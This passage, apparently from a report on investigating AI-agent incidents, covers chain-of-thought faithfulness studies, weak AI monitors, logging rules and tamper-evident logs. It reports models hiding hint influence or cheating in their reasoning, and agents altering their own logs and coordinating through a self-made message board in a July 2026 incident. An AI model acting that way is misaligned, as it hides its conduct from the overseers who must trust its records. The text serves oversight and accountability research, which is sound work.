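Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer or action. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises a test of this from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When training had taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it acknowledged them less than 2 per cent of the time.

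The absence of any mention of an influence in a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the influence was absent. If an investigator starts with a 50 per cent probability that a hint affected DeepSeek-R1, and the reasoning does not mention the hint, that probability falls only to 0.61/1.61, or 38 per cent. This assumes that the model fails to mention 61 per cent of the hints that affect it and never mentions a hint that had no effect.

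Young repeated the test on 12 newer open-weight models with 498 questions, and the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. At the higher rate, silence in the example would lower the probability to about 9 per cent. The rates are uncertain because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Some answers may also have changed by chance rather than because of the hint, which would make the models look less faithful than they were.

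Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. He thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement, but a simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences. Either way, an operator that logged only the answers would lose most of this evidence.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models.

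#### Why the reasoning is still useful

A model can answer many multiple-choice questions without writing anything down, so these tests may understate how faithful its reasoning is on harder work. Du and colleagues cite research which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't succeed without it. An agent planning a long attack probably has to write down part of the plan. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) similarly points out that intent often appears in an agent's reasoning before its actions reveal it.

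Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps others predict what it will do next. A model might, for example, judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Other models then predicted its judgement of a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

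gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. The models' own explanations helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about the model that an outsider could not work out from its answer.

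But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong conclusion. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. An investigator with an agent's saved state could test the agent's stated reason the same way, by changing the circumstances so that the stated reason and a rival explanation predict different actions.

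Written reasoning also has an advantage over much of the evidence in the spoofing trials, because an agent writes it before acting and usually before anyone suspects wrongdoing. Michael Coscia, by contrast, explained his programs after the CFTC had begun asking questions. The advantage is smaller if the developer has trained the model to produce acceptable reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for writing about cheating could lead it to hide the cheating. An investigator therefore needs the training records as well as the agent's log, because the log would not show whether the developer used such penalties.

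#### Reading the reasoning

Even complete reasoning is useful only if the investigator can interpret it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of three AI models to judge whether other models' analyses of security flaws were correct. The panel had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. On one model's analyses, it was right 42 per cent of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53 per cent. Across three models, it identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. This is worrying for large incidents such as the one in July 2026, where the investigators relied on an AI model for most of the reading.

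Many companies that use agents also never receive the full reasoning. Developers often supply only a summary, partly because the original could help competitors train their own models or may contain dangerous information. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can remove sentences that show hesitation, backtracking or self-correction, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Bogdan and colleagues found that such sentences were among the most influential. A company that keeps only summaries may therefore lose the steps that best explain what its agent did.

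### Rules and proposals

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the systems' providers and the organisations that deploy them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The EU has since postponed these duties, and many agents will fall outside the high-risk category. Article 12 sets out what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but does not specifically require them to include the model's context, sampling settings or written reasoning. Six months of logs would probably have been enough for the July 2026 incident, which came to light within days, but not for a case like Navinder Sarao's.

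The Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, under which companies would describe the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". Without a matching duty to keep detailed logs, a company with poor records would have less to report.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, added a section on generative AI to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In announcing the report, FINRA warned that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an AI agent's results hard to trace or explain.

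*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further, recommending that developers record inputs, tool calls and reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. A log can contain the retrieved information and whatever the model wrote about it, but measuring how much that information influenced a decision requires reruns. The document also makes whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents responsible for keeping their records consistent. That would work for a planned team of agents, but the agents in July 2026 communicated through a message board they had set up themselves.

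*Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a standard session log that records prompts, reasoning, replies, and the arguments and results of tool calls. The agent's name and version are optional fields. They should be required, because a firm may be wrong about which version it is running, as Knight Capital was about the software on its eighth server.

### Storage, privacy and control of the logs

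Text takes little storage space. A transcript of five million tokens, at about four characters each, takes up roughly 20 megabytes. Saved copies of an agent's files and software are much larger, and exact reruns also require the operator to keep old models and hardware working. An operator could reasonably keep the text of every run but save complete states only before risky actions, such as payments or deletions. However, an agent may make the important decision long before the risky action, when no complete state was saved.

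Privacy is a more serious problem, since the context may include customers' medical records, passwords or private messages. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its rules, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage. The researchers suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending it if an investigation is needed, and publishing only redacted versions. The initial period should be longer for agents that handle money or other people's accounts. This is a sensible compromise, but it fails if nobody notices the harm before the logs are deleted.

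Trade secrets hinder sharing records more than keeping them. In the 2016 dispute over trading source code, several critics accepted a duty to preserve the code but opposed easy access to it. A similar rule for agents would require developers to keep the full reasoning and the old model versions. It would also set a separate procedure for deciding who may examine them. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work at the developer's premises or through a restricted connection. According to Davies and Bearman, developers have already shared full reasoning with METR under agreed terms.

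Agents can sometimes change their own logs, as some did in July 2026. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The remedy is storage that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones, or that at least reveals such changes. One common method gives each entry a digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

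fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Each log entry can have a fingerprint, which a hash function computes from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing any part of the input produces a completely different fingerprint, so if somebody alters entry 50, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. An outside organisation that holds a recent fingerprint can detect the change without seeing the log, which protects privacy. But this method cannot reveal an action that the operator never logged.

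Records kept by the other party to each action can help an investigator find missing or altered entries in an agent's log. A bank that receives a payment instruction from an agent has its own copy, much as an exchange has its own record of a broker's order. If the agent's log and the bank's used the same identifier for the instruction, the investigator could compare them. The bank has no copy of the agent's context and reasoning, which stay with the operator or the model's developer, either of which may be the company under investigation.
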